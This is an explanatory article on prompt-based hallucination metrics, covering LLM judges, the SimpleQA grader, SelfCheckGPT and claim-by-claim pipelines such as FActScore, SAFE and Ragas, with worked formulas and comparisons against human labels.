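# Prompt-based hallucination metrics and how reliably they measure factual error

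## What is a prompt-based hallucination metric?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent text that is false or that departs from the document they were summarising. Researchers call this hallucination. A prompt-based hallucination metric uses a language model to measure it. The person running the test gives the model the text and written instructions (the prompt), and the model returns a verdict on whether the text contains a hallucination. The tester then combines the verdicts on many texts into a score or a rate. Much of the method's appeal is that the checking model needs no training for the task, while human checking is slow and expensive.

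A model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris, founded in 1887" gets the city right but the date wrong by many centuries. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* to instruct the people who labelled their test data. In one of their prompts, they tell the checking model to look for any claim that contradicts a stored correct answer (here just "Paris") or that is false in a specific detail, such as a name or a date. The reply must contain only a label, 1 for a hallucination and 0 for none, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A model that spots the wrong date would return label 1 with a confidence of, for example, 0.95. Because the stored answer contains no date, the checking model has to rely on what it learned in training. All seven models that Valjakka and colleagues tried passed a simple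 test in which a right answer included a false extra detail.

The model that wrote the answer is the generator, and the model that checks it is the judge. They can be the same model. The stored "Paris" is a reference answer, which comes with the test question and is often only a few words long. In other tasks the generator works from a source, such as an article to summarise or a set of search results, and its output should stay true to that source. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. The Paris answer contains two claims, one about which city is the capital and one about the city's age, and a single false claim is enough for label 1. "Positive" is used as in medical testing, so a positive verdict means that the judge has flagged a hallucination.

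### Two senses of the word

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation with no connection to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the article did not support, even if that part was true. When people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, there was often no source to compare the answer with, and the word came to cover factual error as well.

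An output is faithful if the source or reference answer supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if no claim in it is false, regardless of what any document says. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a news text that gives the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but factually incorrect, while correcting it would make the summary unfaithful. The distinction is still standard in recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but Qi and colleagues note that researchers often conflate the two. Whether a metric measures faithfulness or factual correctness depends on what its prompt tells the judge to look for.

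### Older metrics and the turn to prompting

Automatic checks on generated text are much older than ChatGPT, and the simplest count shared words. ROUGE, a 2004 measure for grading summaries, has a variant called ROUGE-L that finds the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order and compares its length with the length of each text. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how studies of hallucination used this score to test truth, counting an answer as a hallucination if it scored below some cut-off, commonly 0.3. In the French example, where the reference answer is "Paris", the false answer "Paris, founded in 1887" scores 0.40 and passes, while the true answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails because only one of its six words matches. In data from one generator, Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than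 about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below the cut-off, whether or not they were correct.

Embedding measures such as BERTScore score similarity of meaning instead of exact matches. They turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and compare the lists. This lets a paraphrase score well, but a sentence with the wrong year also tends to score well, because different years appear in similar sentences.

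Entailment models test faithfulness more directly. They classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it, and a summary sentence that does not follow from the source counts as unfaithful. These models are trained mostly on pairs of short texts, but news articles are long. SummaC, a metric from 2022, therefore splits the article and summary into sentences and scores every pair. Its simplest version keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages those scores. Question-answering metrics such as FEQA and QuestEval use one model to write questions about the facts in the summary and another to answer them from the source, then compare those answers with the summary's.

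Unlike the metrics above, uncertainty metrics don't need anything to compare the output with. They look for signs that the generator was guessing, either in the probabilities it gave to its own words or in how much its answers change when the question is repeated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports an example that shows why this can work. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement alone showed that it was guessing. But comparing answers doesn't reveal a falsehood that the generator repeats every time.

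By early 2023, the existing metrics for summaries had well-known drawbacks. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) criticize them for heavy computation, dependence on training data, use of several models in sequence, each of which adds uncertainty, and limited agreement with human assessments. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before, and there was already evidence that prompted language models could grade translations well. Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT an article and a summary, explained that a summary is consistent when the article supports all the information in it, and asked it to answer yes or no.

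They tested this on six human-labelled collections of summaries and scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that the judge accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it catches. Random guessing scores about 50%. The plain yes-or-no prompt did not come first on any of the six. A version that also asked ChatGPT to explain its reasoning step by step came first on three, with 74.3% on one of them against 70.4% for the best older metric. On another collection, it lost to a version of SummaC by ten points (79.5% to 89.5%). These gains are modest and uneven, and it is more striking that a general-purpose chatbot could compete with metrics built for the task. Prompting also made metrics easier to change, because a researcher who wants a different definition of hallucination can rewrite a sentence of the prompt, while a trained metric might require new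 training data.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) sorts faithfulness metrics into five classes. Four correspond roughly to the older families: overlap of words or facts, trained classifiers (mostly entailment models), question answering and uncertainty. The fifth is labelled "Prompting-based Metrics" in a diagram caption and "LLM-based" (for large language model) in the text. An LLM judge receives guidelines, the source and the generated text, and returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a grade on a scale. The survey reserves this class for faithfulness and covers factual correctness separately, under fact-checking and uncertainty. However, several of the fact-checking methods it describes also prompt a model, so the name "prompting-based" fits metrics of both kinds.

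### Comparing a metric with human labels

To find out whether a metric works, researchers run it on a set of outputs that people have labeled and count how often its labels match theirs. Suppose people find hallucinations in 20 of 100 answers. The metric flags 25 answers, including 15 of those 20.

| | People find a hallucination | People find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 15 | 10 | 25 |
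| Judge does not flag it | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 10 answers in the top row that people label correct are false positives. The 5 hallucinations in the second row that the judge missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the judge flags, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Raw agreement is the share of all answers that the judge and people label the same way, 15 plus 70 out of 100, or 0.85.

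Raw agreement flatters a judge when hallucinations are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the people on all 80 correct answers and so reach 0.80, only a little below the real judge, without catching a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. If the judge flagged 25% of answers at random and the people 20%, they would both flag 5% of answers (0.25 × 0.20) and both pass 60% (0.75 × 0.80), which makes 0.65 in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

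kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The judge that never flags has an observed agreement of 0.80, which equals its chance agreement, so its kappa is 0.

These figures depend on both the judge and the set of answers. Suppose the same judge grades 1,000 answers from a better generator, only 40 of which contain hallucinations, and makes errors at the same rates as before. It catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags 120 of the 960 correct answers. Recall is still 0.75, but precision drops to 0.20, so four in five flags are false alarms. Raw agreement rises to 0.87, while kappa falls to about 0.27. Precision or kappa measured on one test set may therefore be a poor guide to its value on another where the generator errs more or less often.

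Two people separately labelled 300 of the answers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues and agreed on 271, a raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.81, which can be used as a human benchmark for the metrics. The study also compared older and newer metrics against one person's labels, using answers from three generators. ROUGE-L reached kappas between 0.35 and 0.47, and BERTScore between 0.32 and 0.49. An entailment model at its usual setting scored close to zero because it flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the person had judged correct. A reference answer as short as "Paris" entails very little, so the model treated almost any extra detail as a hallucination. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, given the prompt described at the beginning, reached 0.63 to 0.77.

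ROUGE-L's results depend heavily on the cut-off. Janiak and colleagues kept it at 0.3 and compared ROUGE-L with a prompted judge on 200 answers with human labels. Both had a recall of 0.96, but precision was 0.40 for ROUGE-L and 0.74 for the judge. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary answers. Valjakka and colleagues tuned the cut-off to their data, which lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.07. ROUGE-L then mostly made the opposite error, with 195 missed hallucinations and 63 false alarms. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best cut-off, its kappa was at most 0.48. Prompted judges don't always do better. With the same prompt as GPT-5-mini, the small model Llama-3-8B reached a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.47.

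## How does one prompt produce a verdict or a score?

A judge prompt usually has four parts: a definition of hallucination, the material to check, an instruction and an output format. Kolena's *Prompt-based Hallucination Metric*, a guide in a software company's documentation, contains a typical short example. The prompt defines a hallucination as text that is "incorrect, nonsensical, or not real". It provides a reference answer, described as "a perfect answer", and the generator's answer, and instructs the judge to decide whether the generator's answer is a hallucination. The judge must reply "yes" or "no" and add a reason of about ten words if the reply is "yes".

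The definition should match the material the judge is given, but here it matches only loosely. The definition concerns truth, while the judge has only the reference answer and its own memory to check against. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) has a similar ambiguity in its prompt for news summaries, which covers untruthful or misleading facts "that are not supported by the source text". This wording mixes factual correctness with faithfulness to the source, so either verdict would be defensible for a true statement that the article leaves out.

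A program usually reads the judge's reply, so the output format matters. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, allow their judge to reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", and their prompt repeats this rule three times, partly in capitals. Some judges break the format anyway, and the tester has to decide how to count those replies. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), any unusable verdict counts as "not attempted", as if the generator had declined to answer. The program must also interpret each answer according to the question's wording, since "yes" means a hallucination in some prompts and a supported statement in others.

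### What the judge can see

What a judge can detect depends first on what it has to compare the text with.

| The judge sees | It can detect | It cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer (closed-book) | False claims that conflict with what it learned in training | Errors on subjects it does not know or has wrong; departures from a source |
| A source | Claims that the source contradicts or does not contain | Errors that the output copies from the source |
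| A reference answer | A wrong answer to the question | Errors in the reference answer itself; false extra details, except from memory |

A closed-book judge works on almost any text because the tester needs no other material. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a judge of this kind, using both the model that generated the answers and a different model. When a model judges its own answer, it receives the question and answer in a fresh conversation, without the history in which it wrote the answer. Its training is still the same, so an error learned in training that produced a false answer may also lead the model to approve it.

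A judge that is given a source doesn't need knowledge of the subject, as in the summary tests by Luo and colleagues. But it will also approve a summary that repeats an error in the source, such as the newspaper's wrong album title. A reference answer can also supply a judge's missing knowledge, but only on the point the question was about, which in the Paris example is the city and not the date.

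### The SimpleQA grader

SimpleQA is a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, each with one reference answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe its grader, a prompted ChatGPT model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and returns one of three letters:

- **A, correct:** the answer fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
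- **B, incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference answer in some way, even if it hedges.
- **C, not attempted:** the answer does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

The third grade, "not attempted", separates a generator that admits ignorance from one that makes something up. Much of the prompt consists of examples that show how to tell the grades apart. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, while an answer that gives Malia and admits not knowing the other name is "not attempted". If the reference answer is "120k", then "115k" is correct because it rounds to the same figure, "113k" is incorrect, and "around 100k" is "not attempted".

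One example of a correct answer adds the daughters' birth dates, which aren't in the reference answer. Extra details therefore pass unless they contradict the reference answer, so "Paris, founded in 1887" is correct by the definitions above. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt for the same questions, which also counts an answer as "incorrect" if it "adds a false claim". There, the Paris answer fails, provided the judge knows that the date is wrong. Two graders can therefore use the same questions and the same three letters but measure different things.

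Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each letter, and disagreed with the grader on only two, though they say this was not a formal study. In another check in the same paper, a person who had not helped to write the questions answered 1,000 of them, and the grader marked 56 answers incorrect. Fifteen of those were correct. Because wrong answers were rare, these mistakes made up more than a quarter of the grader's flags. Another 28 pointed to faulty questions or reference answers, from which Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is wrong. A later 1,000-question version, SimpleQA Verified, addresses incorrect labels and other problems, according to *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of the documentation for Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests.

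There are several ways to turn three grades into one number. If c, i and n are the shares of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers, Wei and colleagues' main score is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

They also suggest c − p × i, where the tester chooses the penalty p for a wrong answer. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly and declined most of the rest. GPT-4o leads on F, 38.4 to 35.0, but trails with a penalty of 1, −22.6 to −7.2. The research group Epoch AI reports only the share of correct answers, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, so its leaderboard scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance.

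### From a reply to a score

A plain "yes" or "no" hides how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it might write next. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns these probabilities into a score by adding up those of all tokens that mean yes ("Yes", "YES" and so on) and dividing by the total for yes and no:

p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

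If a judge gives a probability of 0.36 to the yes tokens, 0.54 to the no tokens and 0.10 to everything else, p(yes) is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. The most likely reply is "no", but the score also reflects the judge's uncertainty, so the tester can use it to rank answers that would otherwise tie. This works only if the judge's provider makes the probabilities available.

Another option is a rating scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares several, including 1 to 7, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Testers often convert ratings to a common range afterwards. In one method tested in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a model rates its confidence in each claim of its own answer from 1 to 10. The hallucination score is 1 minus a tenth of the average rating. Because the lowest rating is 1 rather than 0, the score can't exceed 0.9.

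Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with ratings. Judges often give the same one, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, to most texts, and they usually give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Their metric, G-Eval, therefore averages all the possible ratings, weighting each rating s by the probability p(s) that the judge gives it:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

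*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of judgment, scored from 0 to 100. In its example, a judge that is 60% likely to write 30 and 40% likely to write 40 produces a score of 34. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) corrects the G-Eval formula by dividing each rating's probability by the total for all five ratings. Without this step, a judge that put 10% of its probability on other tokens could not score any text above 4.5.

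GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran the prompt 20 times for each text and used the share of runs that gave each rating. The weighting helped only slightly. On the consistency of summaries with their articles, it raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings (1 would mean an identical order) from 0.501 to 0.507. With the older GPT-3.5, the correlation rose from 0.361 to 0.386. Their example prompt for hallucination uses a yes-or-no question instead of a scale. The formula still applies if "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, and the weighted average is then p(yes).

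Repeated runs can also estimate p(yes) directly. Kolena's guide recommends starting with five runs and taking the share of "yes" votes as the score:

score = number of "yes" replies / number of runs

Five runs give only a rough estimate of p(yes). If p(yes) is 0.40, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 5), or about 0.22, and with 20 runs it is still 0.11. The temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, also has to be above zero, or the runs will nearly always give the same vote. Even with many runs, the score measures how often this judge answers "yes" to this prompt, not the probability that the answer is false. A judge that consistently accepts the generator's mistake as true will give it a score near 0.

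### Reasoning and examples in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting has the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The order matters because each token a model writes depends only on what came before it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), the judge first thinks step by step, in up to 256 tokens, about whether an answer is correct, and then receives a second prompt that requires a single yes or no. Kolena also calls its prompt chain-of-thought, but its judge gives the verdict first and then explains it. The explanation may help a human reader, but it comes too late to improve the verdict.

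G-Eval puts the reasoning in the prompt, as a list of evaluation steps that the model writes beforehand from the task description and the criteria. Leaving the list out lowered GPT-4's correlation on consistency from 0.507 to 0.493, again a small difference. Many newer models reason before they reply without being told to, and *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* treats the amount of this reasoning as another setting to vary.

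Written reasoning also affects what p(yes) means. Once the judge has written out a conclusion, the verdict mostly repeats it, so p(yes) tends to be close to 0 or 1 even if a second run would have reached the opposite conclusion. Vote shares don't have this problem, because each run generates new reasoning.

Few-shot examples are sample cases with the right verdict attached, like those about Obama's children in the SimpleQA prompt. They can settle points that a definition leaves open, for example that "Michelle" is enough when the reference answer is "Michelle Obama". But a judge may not follow them. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had four judges compare claims with evidence and choose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough info". The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it. The judges still chose "supports" or "refutes"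 for 21% to 48% of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting.

Some of those dataset labels may be wrong, since nobody has measured how reliable this label is. However, when Xu separately asked two of the judges whether the evidence pointed both ways, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Judges can also choose a middle option too often. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) warns that a judge may answer "unsure" to everything. If each "unsure" counts as half a point, as in some systems, the result looks like a middling score but contains no information.

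### Why a score needs a threshold

A score says that one answer looks more suspicious than another. To label an answer as a hallucination, the tester also has to choose a threshold. Bouchard and Chauhan give "Correct" a confidence of 1, "I am not sure" 0.5 and "Incorrect" 0, and flag an answer when

confidence < τ

where τ (tau) is the threshold. With only three possible scores there are just two useful choices: a τ of 0.5 or less flags only "Incorrect", and a higher one flags "I am not sure" as well. Finer scores leave more room. Bouchard and Chauhan try many thresholds on one set of graded answers, keep the one with the best balance of precision and recall, and test it on other answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, who study scores based on the generator's uncertainty, start from the cost of false alarms. They allow between 1% and 15% of correct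 answers to raise a flag and measure how many hallucinations the score catches within that budget. Both approaches require answers that someone has already graded, even if the judge itself needs no training.

A threshold doesn't help if the scores don't separate good answers from bad ones. Cherif tested a judge on answers from four small models and found that it gave them all nearly the same score, with correct answers getting slightly higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones.

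An example in Kolena's guide shows how much the format can matter. The reference answer is "The duck crossed the road", and the generator's answer is "The duck may not be the one who crossed the road". The first two rows of the table below use GPT-4 replies printed in the guide, which illustrate the method but are not evidence of its accuracy. For the next two rows, suppose that a judge rates agreement with the reference answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), that the probabilities of the five scores are 0.25, 0.20, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, in that order, and that the tester flags anything below 3. The last row applies the SimpleQA definitions.

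| Format | Result | Flagged as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no reply | "no" | No |
| Share of "yes" votes in five runs | 2/5 = 0.4 | No with a threshold of 0.5, yes with 0.3 |
| Most likely rating | 3 | No |
| Probability-weighted rating | 0.25 + 0.40 + 1.05 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55 | Yes |
| SimpleQA grades | Incorrect, because a hedged contradiction still counts | Yes |

The answer is the same in every row. The two ratings also come from the same probabilities, but they disagree because only the average reflects the 45% chance of a rating of 1 or 2. In the SimpleQA row, the verdict depends on the definition, which includes a rule for hedged answers that Kolena's prompt lacks.

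### SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with its alternatives

When there is no source or reference answer, a tester can have the generator produce something to compare with. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, relied on the same sign of guessing as other uncertainty metrics, namely answers that change when the question is repeated. They tried several ways of comparing the answers, and the version with a prompted judge works as follows:

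1. The generator writes the answer that the tester wants to check.
2. The generator responds to the same request N more times, at a higher temperature. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. For each sentence of the original answer, the judge receives one of the new answers as "context" and says whether the context supports the sentence. This happens once for every new answer.
4. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5.
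5. The average over the N replies is the sentence's score, and the average over all sentences is the score of the whole answer.

As a formula, where x(i, n) is the value of the reply for sentence i and new answer n:

S(i) = (x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … + x(i, N)) / N

If 13 of the 20 new answers support a sentence, six don't and one reply is unusable, the score is 6.5 / 20 = 0.325. The judge in SelfCheckGPT answers 20 different questions, and the score mostly reflects how much the generator's own answers differ. The vote share in Kolena's method looks similar, but it reflects any variation in the judge's replies when it is asked an identical question five times.

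Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, with ChatGPT as the judge, on 238 Wikipedia-style biographical passages written by GPT-3. People had labelled each of the 1,908 sentences, and 73% contained at least some false information. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.934 at finding the inaccurate sentences, compared with 0.730 for random scoring, and 0.671 at finding the accurate ones, compared with 0.270. On the inaccurate sentences, the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.875, while an entailment model in place of the prompted judge did almost as well as the judge, at 0.925.

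A harder test left out entirely invented passages and counted only wholly false sentences as hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.532, against 0.297 for random scores. When the judge compared the sentences with the opening of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's other answers, the score rose to 0.653. These were good results for 2023, but they come from one old generator that wrote mostly about individual people and made errors in most of its sentences.

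Using the generator's other answers as a source creates two kinds of error. A true detail that the generator mentions only once gets little support and looks like a hallucination. More seriously, a false statement that appears in every answer gets full support, so SelfCheckGPT scores it 0, the same as a well-known fact. Other metrics that compare answers share this limit. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors, and applies the term when 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) identifies them as the cases that SelfCheckGPT misses.

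Hallucinations that recur across samples can be common. Pawar and colleagues sampled newer generators, including GPT-5.4, usually ten times per question, and grouped the answers by meaning. When the generator hallucinated, all its answers fell into a single group for 39% of questions in a set of ambiguous questions and 99% in a set of financial summaries, the lowest and highest shares reported. The 99% figure may be too high because the grouping relied on embedding similarity, which can miss a changed name or number in a long text. SelfCheckGPT's judge compares single sentences and might detect such a change.

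## How do claim-by-claim pipelines check a long answer?

A claim-by-claim pipeline checks each statement in an answer separately and counts how many are supported. A single verdict gives little information about a long answer, because long answers usually mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, a biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

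### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Pipelines differ in detail, but the full procedure looks like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, usually one sentence at a time. Min and colleagues call them atomic facts, each with one piece of information.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. In "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", for example, it replaces "The film" with the title.
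3. It drops statements that nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and fiction, and sometimes those that don't bear on the question.
4. A search tool looks for evidence on each claim, in a chosen document, in Wikipedia or on the web.
5. A judge reads the claim with the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
6. A formula combines the verdicts into a score for the answer, and the tester averages the scores of many answers.

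The automated version of FActScore leaves out steps 2 and 3. It retrieves five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page, adds one claim and asks the judge "True or False?". SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Google DeepMind, 2024) goes through all six steps and by default runs five Google searches per claim. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) merges the first three steps into one prompt. The prompt gives the model a sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and has it extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. This method extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and almost none from its short stories.

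Some recent extraction prompts include more steps. The one in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) has a small Llama model split the sentences, replace pronouns, restore omitted relations of time and cause, add missing context, and check that each claim is concrete enough to verify.

All these steps take time and money. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when it processed claims one after another, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) replaces the separate stages of VeriScore with a single model call.

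### Three formulas

FActScore is the share of claims that a chosen knowledge source supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A generator's score is the average over its answers, excluding those where it declined to respond. Min and colleagues say this formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond reasonable dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting those assumptions.

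The formula measures precision only, so a generator can raise its score by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to compare five training methods for making a small Llama model more factual. One method produced biographies averaging three words. They had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.37 against 0.35 for the untrained model, but averaged 0.4 supported claims against the untrained model's 12.

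SAFE's score adds a measure of recall, but it is hard to say what a complete answer would contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, SAFE's designers considered it impossible in most cases to list every fact that belongs in a long answer. They let the tester set a target number K of supported facts instead. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

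precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. With K = 20, the three-word biographies scored about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model. VeriScore uses the same formula and sets K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models being compared.

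If the tester has a full reference answer, recall can be measured without a target number. Ragas is an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, mainly those that answer from retrieved documents. Its metric, described in *Factual Correctness*, splits both the generator's answer and the reference answer into claims and compares the two lists. Despite its name, the metric measures faithfulness to the reference answer. Ragas uses "positive" in the opposite sense from hallucination detection. A true positive (TP) is a claim in the answer that is also in the reference, a false positive (FP) is a claim in the answer that is not in the reference, and a false negative (FN) is a claim in the reference that the answer leaves out.

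precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tester gets F1 by default but can ask for precision or recall alone. In the documentation's example, the answer states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the reference also states that it is 1,000 feet tall. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

### One answer, three scores

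Suppose a tester asks about Elsa Brandt, an imaginary astronomer, and the generator writes, "Elsa Brandt was an astronomer, born in Bergen in 1921. She taught at the University of Oslo and discovered a comet. She also played the cello in a local orchestra." The comet claim is false, and the cello claim is true but appears only in a local newspaper. The answer omits that she directed an observatory, a fact that appears in both her encyclopedia article and the reference answer.

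| Claim | True? | Encyclopedia article (FActScore) | Web search (SAFE) | Reference answer (Ragas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was an astronomer | Yes | Supported | Supported | Present |
| She was born in Bergen | Yes | Supported | Supported | Present |
| She was born in 1921 | Yes | Supported | Supported | Present |
| She taught at the University of Oslo | Yes | Supported | Supported | Present |
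| She discovered a comet | No | Not supported | Not supported | Absent |
| She played the cello | Yes | Not supported | Supported | Absent |
| Omitted: she directed an observatory | Yes | Not counted | Not counted | False negative |

With a target of K = 8 for SAFE, the scores are:

| Metric | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 4/6 = 0.67 | None | 0.67 |
| SAFE (F1@8) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0.71 |
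| Ragas (F1) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.73 |

Five of the six claims are true, so the real precision is 0.83. FActScore and Ragas both count the cello claim as an error. SAFE gets the precision right if its search finds the newspaper article. If it doesn't, precision falls to 0.67, recall to 0.50 and the score to 0.57. The choice of K matters more in this example, since setting K to 4 would raise the score from 0.71 to 0.91.

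Only the Ragas score reflects the missing observatory. SAFE's recall depends on the number of supported claims, so it would be the same whichever facts the answer left out. Ragas can also count one mistake twice. Suppose Brandt did discover a comet, but the answer dates it to 1958 and the reference to 1956. The wrong date is a false positive, the missing right date is a false negative, and F1 falls to 0.67.

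### How FActScore's designers tested it

Min and colleagues first collected human scores for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity AI. InstructGPT split the texts into claims, and annotators corrected the result, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelancers with fact-checking experience, who had passed a two-hour test, then compared each claim with Wikipedia. Two people labelled a tenth of the texts, and they agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity. The human FActScores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity.

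The automated metric came within two percentage points of all three, but only when the method varied by generator. A small Llama judge combined with a second, statistical check was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for Perplexity. Without the second check, the same judge was off by 0.1 points for Perplexity, but by 14.1 for InstructGPT and 17.1 for ChatGPT. A tester with a new generator can't know in advance which version to trust, and Min and colleagues recommend running two and reporting how well their scores correlate.

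A close average also doesn't mean that the individual verdicts are right. Random labels would have missed the InstructGPT score by only 7.5 points, because that score is near 50%. ChatGPT, used as a judge, was better than the Llama combination at finding unsupported claims in biographies that ChatGPT itself had written (an F1 of 0.80 against 0.71). Yet its estimate of the overall score was worse, 6.8 points too high, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The Llama combination made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out, so it is good enough for ranking generators but not for telling a reader which sentences to distrust.

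### Did SAFE outdo human annotators?

Google DeepMind's paper on SAFE made a stronger claim, describing its results as "superhuman rating performance". According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's verdicts matched human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the human work. The team then used SAFE to compare 13 language models on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which cover 38 topics.

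Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" might mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker. VentureBeat agreed that the claim would need a comparison with experts and asked for more detail about the human raters.

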